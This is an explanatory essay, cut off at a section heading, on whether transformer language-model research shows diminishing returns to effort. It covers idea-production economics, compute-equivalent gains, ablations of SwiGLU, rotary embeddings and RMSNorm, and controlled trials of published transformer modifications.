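# Evidence of fishing-out in transformer language-model research

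## What fishing-out means and how progress is measured

Fishing-out is the fall in improvement per unit of research effort as researchers use up the easier ideas in a field. The term compares the field to a pond where the first anglers catch the easiest fish and later ones wait longer for each catch. Economists have applied the idea mostly to whole economies and to technologies such as computer chips and crop seeds. It applies just as well to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Almost all of these models use a basic design called the transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Researchers have since proposed many changes to it. Language models have improved enormously over the same period, but researchers disagree about how much of the improvement came from these changes and how much came from better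 data, larger scale and additional kinds of training.

### The transformer and how developers train it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of identically structured blocks. Inside a block, attention moves information between tokens. Each token's query is compared with the keys of the tokens before it, and the token receives a mixture of their values, weighted by how well the query and keys match. A feed-forward layer then transforms each vector separately, using matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear function, called the activation function, between them. Normalization rescales the vectors to keep their numbers from becoming too large or too small during training. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, so a position encoding adds that information.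 After the last block, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

The way transformers are built and trained has changed less than the volume of research might suggest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, turned a small present-day transformer back into something like an early one by reverting four things: the activation function, the type and placement of normalization, the position encoding, and the schedule for shrinking the training steps. Their comparison leaves out some larger changes. Raschka (2025) reports in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, a yearly review of the field, that the leading models at the end of 2025 were still transformers of the familiar kind, but the openly released ones had mostly adopted forms of attention that need less computation and mixture-of-experts layers, in which only a few of many sub-networks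 work on each token.

Training begins with pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Developers track this stage by the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.5 to choosing among about 12. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) times the number of training tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

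Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model uses what it has learned. It includes instruction tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer or answers a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Pretraining loss captures little of the effect of this stage, because a model can become far more useful without predicting web text any better. This is one reason why judgments of progress depend so much on the measure chosen.

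### Compute-equivalent gain

Raw differences in loss are hard to interpret, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. For their small modern transformers, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curve

$$L - 1.9 = 86.2 \times C^{-0.093}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the training compute, and 1.9 an estimate of the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is never fully predictable. On this curve, doubling the compute removes only about 6 per cent of the loss above that floor. Put the other way round, a design change that removes 6 per cent of it is worth as much as twice the compute.

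Researchers therefore often express improvements directly in terms of compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed to reach the same performance. Suppose the 1-billion-parameter model above reaches a loss of 3.0 after 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but needs only 0.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach the same loss with a new activation function. The gain is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. The older recipe is the reference algorithm, the method the new one is compared with.

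This example treats the gain as a single number, which is valid only if the gain is the same at any scale. Gundlach and colleagues generalize it to a function $f(C)$, defined so that training with the new method on $C/f(C)$ operations matches training with the old method on $C$. If $f$ is constant, an experiment on a small model is enough to find it. If $f$ grows with $C$, the gain is scale-dependent, and a figure from a small model understates what a large developer would get. They found such a case when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network it displaced. The gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

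Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends heavily on the choice of reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate the gain for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise the same. Measured against an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63 per cent a year, but measured against an ordinary transformer, it stays at a factor of 2. The algorithm is the same throughout the series, so the 63 per cent growth comes entirely from the increase in compute. Anyone who uses a fast-rising efficiency trend to argue about fishing-out first has to rule out this explanation.

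The measure leaves out some useful work. FlashAttention computes attention with less movement of data in memory. This saves time and energy but does not change the number of operations, so it yields no gain in training FLOP. Some changes to normalization matter mainly because they keep long training runs from failing.

An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses "software progress" to mean improvements in both algorithms and data. It defines "effective compute" as training compute multiplied by the accumulated efficiency gain, so a developer whose methods are ten times as efficient as some baseline gets from 10²⁴ FLOP what the baseline would get from 10²⁵. Economic models of research are meant to explain this accumulated gain.

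### The research production model

A steady rate of improvement in a technology does not show how much research effort sustained it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. Their leading example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which held up for nearly half a century. By the end of their data, sustaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year.

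The standard model of this process is one equation, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, take from the economist Charles Jones and apply to software among other things:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of efficiency, so the left side is its proportional growth rate. $R$ is research effort, mainly researchers' labour and the compute they use for experiments, and $k$ is a constant.

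The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 for technology in general, which means that doubling the number of researchers overnight would speed progress up by a factor of about 1.7. Progress doesn't double because some of the newcomers duplicate what others are doing, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as the technology advances. If β is zero, the next 10 per cent improvement is as easy to find as the last. Fishing-out means that β is above zero, so the higher $A$ already is, the less growth a given effort produces.

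The returns parameter, r = λ/β, combines the two. Multiplying the equation by $A^{\beta}$ and integrating shows that $A^{\beta}$ rises in proportion to the accumulated total of $R^{\lambda}$. If λ = 1 and $A$ is well above its starting level, $A$ is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power 1/β, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate as yearly effort, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

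Suppose λ = 1 and r = 1.5, so that β = 2/3, and research effort doubles every year. Once growth is steady, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year.

| Year | Research effort | Efficiency | Growth over the next year | Growth rate per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.8× | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8× | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.8× | 1/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 22.6 | 2.8× | 1/8 |

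The efficiency column alone shows a steady trend, although each unit of effort achieves half as much every year. Steady progress can hide fishing-out as long as effort keeps growing. If effort stayed at 8 from year 3 onward, efficiency would rise by a factor of 2.2 over the next year, then by 1.7 and 1.5 in the two years after that.

Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of hardware, so each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. Suppose each system writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes one system two papers, or two months. The second doubling takes three papers because ideas are harder to find, but two systems now share the work, so they finish in a month and a half. If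 the second doubling takes six papers instead, they need three months and progress slows. The boundary between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1, where each doubling needs exactly twice the work of the one before.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The easy ideas are gone" can mean that research productivity is falling, that r itself is falling as a line of research ages, or that a hard ceiling is near. People often conflate these claims, but they need quite different evidence.

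Falling research productivity is the mildest claim. Bloom and colleagues found it in nearly every case they examined, so it is close to what one should expect by default. One exception is cancer research, where years of life saved per clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s before falling steeply, so a young field may get easier before it gets harder. Showing a fall for transformers would require time series of both efficiency and effort over the same years.

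A list of small gains from individual modifications is not enough to show fishing-out. Suppose that a typical successful idea once gave a gain of 1.5 and now gives 1.05, but that better tools let a researcher find ten such ideas in the time one used to take. Ten gains of 1.05 compound to about 1.6, so research productivity would have risen. Crowding can also be mistaken for fishing-out, because when λ is below 1, a growing field gets less from each researcher even if β is zero. Distinguishing the two requires observations from several periods. Erdil and colleagues say this takes at least four measurements of efficiency, with effort known throughout, and more if the data are noisy.

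The claim that r is falling is much stronger than the claim that research productivity is falling, because in the standard model productivity falls even though r is constant. Similar declines in productivity can also occur with very different values of r. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year for Moore's law and 5.3 per cent for the US economy as a whole, but they estimated β at 0.2 for Moore's law and 3.4 for the economy. With λ = 1, that gives an r of 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the economy. Chip research became less productive quickly because chips had improved so much, and each doubling of research effort still produced a large improvement.

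Evidence that r is falling would have to come from estimates for successive periods, for example 1.5 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative effort in the years after 2017 and 0.5 recently. Progress per year can slow even if r never changes. If a field of constant size starts with one year's work behind it, its cumulative effort doubles after one year, then after two more, then after four more, so the same gain in efficiency takes longer each time.

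Even with β above zero, efficiency in the model grows without limit as long as research continues. The claim that a ceiling is near therefore needs support from outside the model, such as a theoretical minimum for the compute a given capability requires, or data in which efficiency flattens towards a fixed level while effort keeps rising. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Forethought's paper, models the distance to the limits of software as well as the returns to research. The floor of 1.9 in the loss curve above is not evidence for an efficiency ceiling, because it limits how well any language model can predict the text, not how little compute it could take to reach that limit.

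A long run of small improvements is weak evidence of a ceiling. Erdil and colleagues trace the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. Efficiency rose gradually, with small fluctuations, then jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. No one could have told from the earlier improvements how much room for improvement was left.

The Stockfish jump illustrates a wider objection, which Bloom and colleagues take seriously: each product line may run out of improvements while inventors keep opening new ones, as electric power followed steam. Activation functions could be fished out while transformer design is not, and transformer design could be fished out while AI software as a whole is not. Bloom and colleagues address this for the US economy by adding up all research effort, which has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s without a matching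 rise in productivity growth. The same check for language models would need a total for research effort, for which the evidence is thinnest.

It is unclear how to measure research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that counting researchers leaves out the growth of compute for experiments, and that a narrow measure of a young field grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. The choice of measure can dominate the estimate of r. If efficiency triples every year and the relevant effort is that of the few teams working on frontier models, doubling yearly, r is about 1.6. If the relevant effort is machine-learning research in general, growing by 20 per cent a year, r is about 6. Erdil and colleagues also report that the available effort series often fit the data no better than the assumption that effort has no effect, which is a reason to be wary of any precise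 figure for r, high or low.

### The claim under test and its rival

The strongest version of the fishing-out claim is that researchers found most of the gains available from the transformer design within a few years of 2017. On this view, later refinements together add only a modest, roughly fixed factor, and the large gains have come from scale, data and post-training. Gundlach and colleagues agree about the design. The changes they tested account for less than a tenfold gain in total, and they suggest that future progress may depend on fundamentally new architectures. Epoch AI reports Beren Millidge's argument that most of the progress came from better data.

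The strongest opposing claim is that the efficiency of AI software still doubles faster than the research effort behind it (r is above 1), and that design looks exhausted mainly because researchers test new ideas on models too small for the benefits to appear. Forethought agrees with the central part, that r is probably above 1, while accepting that ideas are getting harder to find. But its definition of software includes data and post-training as well as architecture, so r could be above 1 for software as a whole even if transformer design were largely fished out.

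## SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and RMSNorm

Three refinements account for most of the difference between the transformer block of 2017 and the one that became common in the 2020s. SwiGLU changes the feed-forward layer, rotary embeddings change how attention accounts for word order, and RMSNorm simplifies normalization, which developers also moved within the block. Researchers introduced all of these changes between about 2018 and 2021. They are well-documented improvements to the design itself, so they are a fair test of how much such improvements help and whether the size of the gains is evidence for or against fishing-out.

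### A gate in the feed-forward layer

The original feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector $x$ by a matrix, sets every negative number in the result to zero (an activation function called ReLU), and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the constant terms that many implementations leave out, this is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(xW_1,\,0)\,W_2$$

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of the layer with a gated linear unit, which computes two separate projections of $x$ and multiplies them together number by number. SwiGLU is one version of it:

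$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its output is close to zero when its input $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. The first projection acts as a gate that scales each number in the second by an amount that depends on the token.

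The third matrix would make the layer half as large again, so Shazeer cut its inner width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, which kept parameters and operations equal. He then trained each version to fill in missing stretches of web text. After 524,288 steps the loss was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU. Swish without the gate gave 1.683, slightly worse than ReLU. A gate with no activation function gave 1.648, an improvement over ReLU about 70 per cent as large as SwiGLU's. The gate's multiplication evidently matters much more than the shape of the activation function.

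It is less clear why the multiplication helps. One intuition is that a product lets the layer respond directly to combinations of features, while the older layer has to approximate them by adding clipped sums. Shazeer gave no explanation and credited the results to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, and looks for them in how gating changes the course of training. The advantage seems solid. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a loss of 1.806 with SwiGLU and 1.865 with the standard layer at the same number of operations.

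### Position as rotation

The 2017 transformer adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector before the first block. The same numbers then encode both position and meaning, and the model has to learn from data that tokens 5 and 3 have the same relative position as tokens 105 and 103. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary embeddings (RoPE), which build relative position into attention.

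The method works on the queries and keys. It splits each vector of $d$ numbers into pairs, treats every pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. A token at position $m$ has its pair number $j$ (counting from zero) turned by $m\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is usually $10000^{-2j/d}$. Attention compares a query with a key by their dot product, which in a plane depends only on the two lengths and the angle between them. If that angle was $\varphi$ before the rotation, the pair's contribution to the score of a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ becomes

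$$|q|\,|k|\,\cos\big(\varphi + (m-n)\,\theta_j\big)$$

The absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance $m-n$. The pairs rotate at very different speeds. The first completes a circle about every six tokens, which separates close neighbours. In a vector of 64 numbers, the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens, so it can encode long distances.

Su and colleagues also claim that the influence of one token on another decays with distance, and that the method can handle sequences of different lengths. The rotation adds no learned parameters, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes its arithmetic as negligible next to that of attention. But *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found that common implementations spend noticeable time splitting and merging vectors, which a count of operations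 doesn't show.

### Normalization without the mean, and in a different place

A sub-layer $F$ (attention or the feed-forward layer) does not replace the token's vector but adds its output to it, through what is known as a residual connection. The 2017 design normalizes after the addition, and the later design normalizes only the copy that goes into the sub-layer:

$$\text{2017: } x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}\big(x + F(x)\big) \qquad \text{later: } x \leftarrow x + F\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x)\big)$$

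The later arrangement, pre-norm, leaves an uninterrupted path of additions from the first block to the last, with one more normalization before the prediction. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that the older arrangement, post-norm, starts training with large gradients near the output, so full-sized steps make training unstable. Developers had worked around this with warm-up, a phase in which the steps start tiny and grow.

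In their German-to-English translation test, a post-norm model had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of about 34 with a 4,000-step warm-up and 8.45 without one. With a warm-up of only 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate, which controls the size of each update to the model, and 2.77 at twice that rate. Pre-norm models needed no warm-up and reached comparable results in less training time.

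RMSNorm is a separate change to the normalization formula. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a vector's $n$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm:}\ \ \frac{a_i-\mu}{\sigma}\,g_i \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm:}\ \ \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j^2}}\,g_i$$

where $g_i$ is a learned scale. With every $g_i$ equal to 1, LayerNorm turns (3, 1, −1, 1) into roughly (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0), and RMSNorm turns it into (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58). Doubling all four inputs changes neither result. Adding 10 to all four changes only the second.

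In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) hypothesised that only LayerNorm's insensitivity to scale matters. In a recurrent translation model, RMSNorm scored 22.4 BLEU against 22.6 for LayerNorm, and 1,000 training steps took 501 seconds instead of 665. Across their models, RMSNorm cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent at similar quality, so its main benefit is speed.

### The gain from each change

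Gundlach and colleagues measured these changes by ablation. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time, and retuned the learning rate for each variant. They then compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| GELU (a smooth activation function like Swish) to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
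| Sinusoidal to rotary positions | 1.44 |
| Post-norm to pre-norm, both with RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm, both pre-norm | 1.09 |
| Differences between learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

Every gain is below 2, as is the measured gain from a better optimizer (1.67). Moving the normalization produced a larger gain than either change that gave the model a new way to compute something.

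The experiment was tiny, though. A loss of 5.3 is very poor for a language model, equivalent to choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model with 3.6 million parameters has room for vectors of only about 70 numbers. The fixed ratio of width to depth then implies about four layers, whereas pre-norm has its clearest advantage in deep models. The sequences were 128 tokens long, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary embeddings to depend on sequence length. The standard recipe also included warm-up, so the 1.87 figure leaves out one of the main benefits of pre-norm, which is that developers can skip warm-up.

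### Why the gains do not multiply

If improvements were independent, their gains would multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with their early-style transformer, which reverts all four components at once. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern model was only 1.33 times as efficient as the early-style one. All the changes since the LSTM baseline, including the switch to the transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, where multiplication predicts 21.7. The step from the LSTM to the early transformer contributes a factor of about 6 to both figures, so the whole shortfall comes from the four refinements.

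They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in a Model T because nothing around it fits. An ablation that reverts one part therefore measures the lost benefit of the newer part plus the damage from the mismatch. Adding up several ablations counts mismatch damage several times, although a design with all the old parts would have none.

Gains can also overlap because two changes fix the same problem. Warm-up and pre-norm both prevent unstable early training steps, so a researcher who already uses one gains less from adding the other. Most of the improvement is then attributed to whichever change came first, and the second looks like a small improvement even if it would have been a large one on its own.

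Multiplying the separate gains overstates the combined gain, but the size of the overstatement is less certain. The combined gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains come from training runs at a single size. Taken literally, the numbers would mean that reverting the placement of normalization alone (1.87) did more harm than reverting it along with three other things (1.33). In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues also give combined gains from individual training runs, which are 2.7 for the four refinements and 5.9 over the LSTM. The 2.7 is a quarter below the 3.55 predicted by multiplying, so multiplying may overstate the refinements' combined gain by a factor of perhaps 1.3, rather than the factor of 2.7 implied by the fitted curves.

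A second set of experiments also shows only slight overlap. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) first estimated gains from older papers. They estimated a gain of 1.7 times for rotary embeddings, because a rotary model with 65 million parameters did about as well on language tests as a model with 110 million after the same number of steps. For layer normalization they used 1.67 times, because an LSTM with it needed about 60 per cent as many steps as one without it. Both figures are rough, and the second measures the effect of having normalization at all, not of where it is placed or whether it subtracts the mean.

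They then trained small GPT-2-style models for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the baseline's final loss.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the strong combined result shows the methods cooperating. But the separate gains (FlashAttention's were 1.06 and 1.00) multiply to 3.65 and 1.92, and the combined gains are about 5 per cent lower, which is slight evidence of interference instead. The shortfall is far smaller than in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, perhaps because the two methods here deal with quite different problems.

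Single multipliers like these are also noisy because they depend on the chosen loss target. In the larger model, rotary embeddings lowered the final loss by 0.144 and layer normalization by only 0.044, but layer normalization has the higher gain because it reached the target sooner. A lower target would have reversed the ranking.

### From small gains to fishing-out

These numbers alone do not establish fishing-out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, interprets the results of Gundlach and colleagues as showing that SwiGLU, pre-norm with RMSNorm, rotary embeddings, a better schedule and better tokenizers together improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. It cites the history of language models as modest support for the view that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency available for their goal. The limit of 1.5 is consistent with the lower estimate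 of 1.33 but not with the 2.7 from individual runs. Even at 2.7, these refinements explain only a small part of the improvement in language models since 2017.

But fishing-out is about gain per unit of effort, and at least one of these gains took little effort. Shazeer wrote his paper alone. His training steps took about 0.15 seconds each on a cluster of 32 processor cores, so all the pretraining runs he reports, for eight versions of the layer, add up to about eleven days on that cluster. If the gain of 1.17 holds for large models, it saves about 15 per cent of the compute of every later training run, which is a large return on that effort. This calculation leaves out the ideas that he and others tried without success, which a proper measure of research productivity would have to include.

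The gains also do not shrink over time, as one would expect if researchers were using up the easy ideas. Pre-norm, which others had proposed by 2018, gave 1.87, RMSNorm in 2019 gave 1.09, SwiGLU in 2020 gave 1.17 and rotary embeddings in 2021 gave 1.44. But four points are far too few for a trend, and the list contains only ideas that developers went on to adopt. The dates are more suggestive than the sizes, because all four ideas appeared within about four years of the original transformer, and the modern model that Gundlach and colleagues built from recent recommendations still uses them. One would expect this if researchers had found the good refinements to the block early, but also if developers had stopped looking hard for replacements because a settled design is convenient and other work was more productive.

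The compute measure also misses gains in stability, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules. In the translation experiments of Xiong and colleagues, for example, the post-norm model without warm-up stayed far below the target score, so no figure such as 1.87 can express the gain from fixing it. For a developer planning a months-long training run, a lower risk of failure can matter more than a 9 per cent saving in compute. Later researchers also extended rotary embeddings to much longer texts, a benefit that a test on 128 tokens can't measure.

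One remaining doubt is whether tests on small models miss gains that appear at scale. This does happen with some methods. Sanderson and colleagues found that sparse attention, in which each token looks at only some of the earlier ones, had a gain of 0.52 in the smaller model, meaning it roughly doubled the compute needed, and 0.96 in the larger. A researcher who tested only the smaller model would have dropped the method. The evidence is mixed for the refinements in this section. In the same experiments, the gains from rotary embeddings and layer normalization shrank as the model grew, although two model sizes and unfinished training runs are a weak basis for a trend.

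The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted weakly suggest the opposite, that the modern transformer's advantage grows with compute. Loss above the floor falls with compute to the power −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.089 for the early-style one, a difference that they treat as negligible. Taken at face value, it would roughly double the modern design's advantage, from 1.33 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to about 2.7 at 10²² FLOP, the compute of a large model in 2023. On the higher estimate, the advantage would rise from 2.7 to about 5.6. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so this extrapolates far beyond the data.

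## Controlled trials of many transformer modifications

Developers kept SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and RMSNorm, so the gains from these ideas don't show how many others failed. Two studies provide some evidence about the failures. In each, researchers added each of a set of published modifications to the same model and trained every version with the same recipe. Both studies found that most of the modifications did not help.

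### Fifty-one variants of a small model

Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google published the first of these studies, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, in 2021. They had noticed that the most widely used transformers contained few of the many changes researchers had proposed. They suggested that either the original design was close to perfect or the changes worked only in the settings where their inventors had tried them.

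Their baseline had 223 million parameters and the layout of the original 2017 transformer, except that it used pre-norm and a relative position encoding. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. Separately, they trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. They kept either the number of parameters or the number of operations close to the baseline's where they could, and used the same training settings for nearly every variant.

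Their main table lists 51 variants, of which 15 finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. Only seven of the 15 matched the baseline in both parameters and operations: five versions of the gated feed-forward layer, RMSNorm, and a deeper but narrower model. The other eight had more parameters, up to 1.1 billion in the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model. Some margins were also tiny. Using separate token vectors for input and output lowered the loss by 0.004, while short repeat runs of the baseline varied by about 0.005.

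Narang and colleagues observed that most of the useful changes were minor or made the model larger or slower. Several of the others came from researchers who worked in the codebase used for the study, so a change's benefit may depend on details of the software in which its inventors developed it.

They also considered whether unusual code or tasks, implementation mistakes or a lack of tuning could explain the results. Their code was not unusual, since one of the original transformer's inventors had helped to create it, and their tasks were standard. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that they were correct. They tested the effect of tuning on one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block repeatedly. After 25 attempts, its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182 at that stage.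 They concluded that modifications often fail to transfer between implementations and applications. But tuning removed about 60 per cent of this method's deficit, so the test does not rule out that tuning would have made other methods succeed.

### Nineteen modifications at larger scale

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar trial at Tencent with mostly newer ideas. They count 20 modifications, including the unmodified baseline, so they tested 19. Their baseline had 1.2 billion parameters and already used SwiGLU, rotary embeddings and RMSNorm. They report training each model on about 23 billion tokens, but their stated batch size and number of steps multiply to twice that.

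They scored every model by its average accuracy on 12 standard tests, which cover areas such as common sense, school science, reading comprehension and general knowledge. To find out how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline three times with different random seeds. It scored 48.2, 48.15 and 48.5 per cent, a standard deviation of 0.21 points. They also trained Softpick and QK-Norm with three seeds each, and every other modification with one.

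Testing many ideas at once produces false successes. If 19 useless changes each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 62 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by 19, which raises the threshold from about two standard deviations to three. Six modifications beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, seven were too close to distinguish from it, and six were worse by more than two. Only Softpick and HybridNorm passed the higher threshold.

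| Modification | What it changes | Difference at 1.2B (points) | In standard deviations | Difference at 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to zero | +0.9 | +4.5 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Pre-norm for attention, post-norm for feed-forward | +0.7 | +3.2 | training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Adds a close relative of SwiGLU | +0.3 | +1.6 | +1.7 |
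| Hyper-connections | Adds a second residual path | −2.0 | −9.8 | training failed |
| Attention residuals | Mixes the outputs of earlier layers | −6.1 | −29.5 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Rescales attention scores by text length | −6.2 | −29.9 | training failed |
| Sigmoid attention | Weights each token independently | −16.1 | −77.7 | −18.0 |

Softpick, as Zhao and colleagues implemented it, subtracts an equal share from every attention weight and sets negative results to zero, so weak matches can receive no weight at all. With four tokens, the equal share is 0.25, so weights of 0.7, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05 become 0.45, 0, 0 and 0.

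They next trained 13 configurations, including the baseline, at 3 billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm failed under all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. This fits the post-norm instability that Xiong and colleagues described in 2020, since HybridNorm uses post-norm in the feed-forward layer. The seven promising modifications that finished training all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their order changed considerably, with Softpick dropping from first to sixth.

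### How large a gain the trial could detect

The trial could not detect gains as small as those from most refinements that developers adopted. Trained on the same number of tokens, the baseline scored 1.6 points better at 3 billion parameters than at 1.2 billion, so a gain of 1.6 points corresponds to about 2.5 times the training compute. A modification needed a gain of about 0.6 points to remain significant after the correction, which corresponds to roughly 1.4 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17 for SwiGLU, which would have added about 0.3 points in this trial and counted as a failure. The conversion is rough because it relies on one baseline run at 3 billion parameters.

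The results at 3 billion parameters also suggest that some of the apparent failures were small improvements. All seven promising candidates beat the baseline, including two that had been indistinguishable from it at the smaller size. But Zhao and colleagues compared all seven with the same baseline run, so if that run happened to score low, every candidate would look better than it was.

The evidence for the two successes at 1.2 billion parameters is weaker than their ranking suggests, because three runs give only a crude estimate of the standard deviation. A t-test that allows for this gives HybridNorm's single run a p-value of about 0.11, even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Softpick's three-seed comparison gives a p-value of 0.0053, which rises to 0.10 when multiplied by 19 for the correction. The number of successes could therefore range from zero under a strict standard to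 12 if every modification that scored above the baseline average counts.

### Similar loss, very different scores

Zhao and colleagues judged models by test scores because loss can be misleading, and sigmoid attention is their most striking example. Ordinary attention uses the softmax function to make the weights on earlier tokens add up to one, so a strong match takes weight away from the others. Sigmoid attention turns each match score into a weight separately. The model using it had a final loss of 2.547 against the baseline's 2.489, which they put at 2.4 per cent worse, but its average test score was 32.2 per cent against the baseline's 48.3. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, its accuracy was almost zero, compared with 42 per cent for the baseline.

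On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a 2.4 per cent difference in loss would correspond to nearly a threefold difference in compute, although they used different data. But by the measure above, a threefold difference in compute corresponds to only about two points on the tests, so a fall of 16 points is far out of proportion to the difference in loss.

The explanation is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues argue that sigmoid attention has trouble concentrating on one token, which LAMBADA requires. Their version also divides every weight by the sequence length, so in a text of 1,024 tokens no token can receive a weight above about a thousandth. Versions without that division might do better. The drops Zhao and colleagues report on individual tests would also lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16.

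Other results in the trial show the same mismatch. SSMax and attention residuals both lowered the average score by about six points, but SSMax raised the loss by only 0.07 and attention residuals raised it by 0.33. Small differences in loss are also hard to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware, its average score changed by only 0.01 points, but its loss changed by 0.015, which is more than QK-Norm's improvement of 0.012.

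Across the variants that Narang and colleagues tested in 2021, pretraining loss and language-understanding scores had a rank correlation of 0.87, but there were large exceptions. Transparent attention had a loss only 2 per cent worse than the baseline's, but its language-understanding score was 54.3, compared with the baseline's 71.7. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on a mixture-of-experts model, likewise describes held-out loss as a poor predictor of how models rank on benchmarks. Compute-equivalent gains calculated from loss are therefore also an unreliable guide to benchmark performance.

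### Fixed settings and a chosen set

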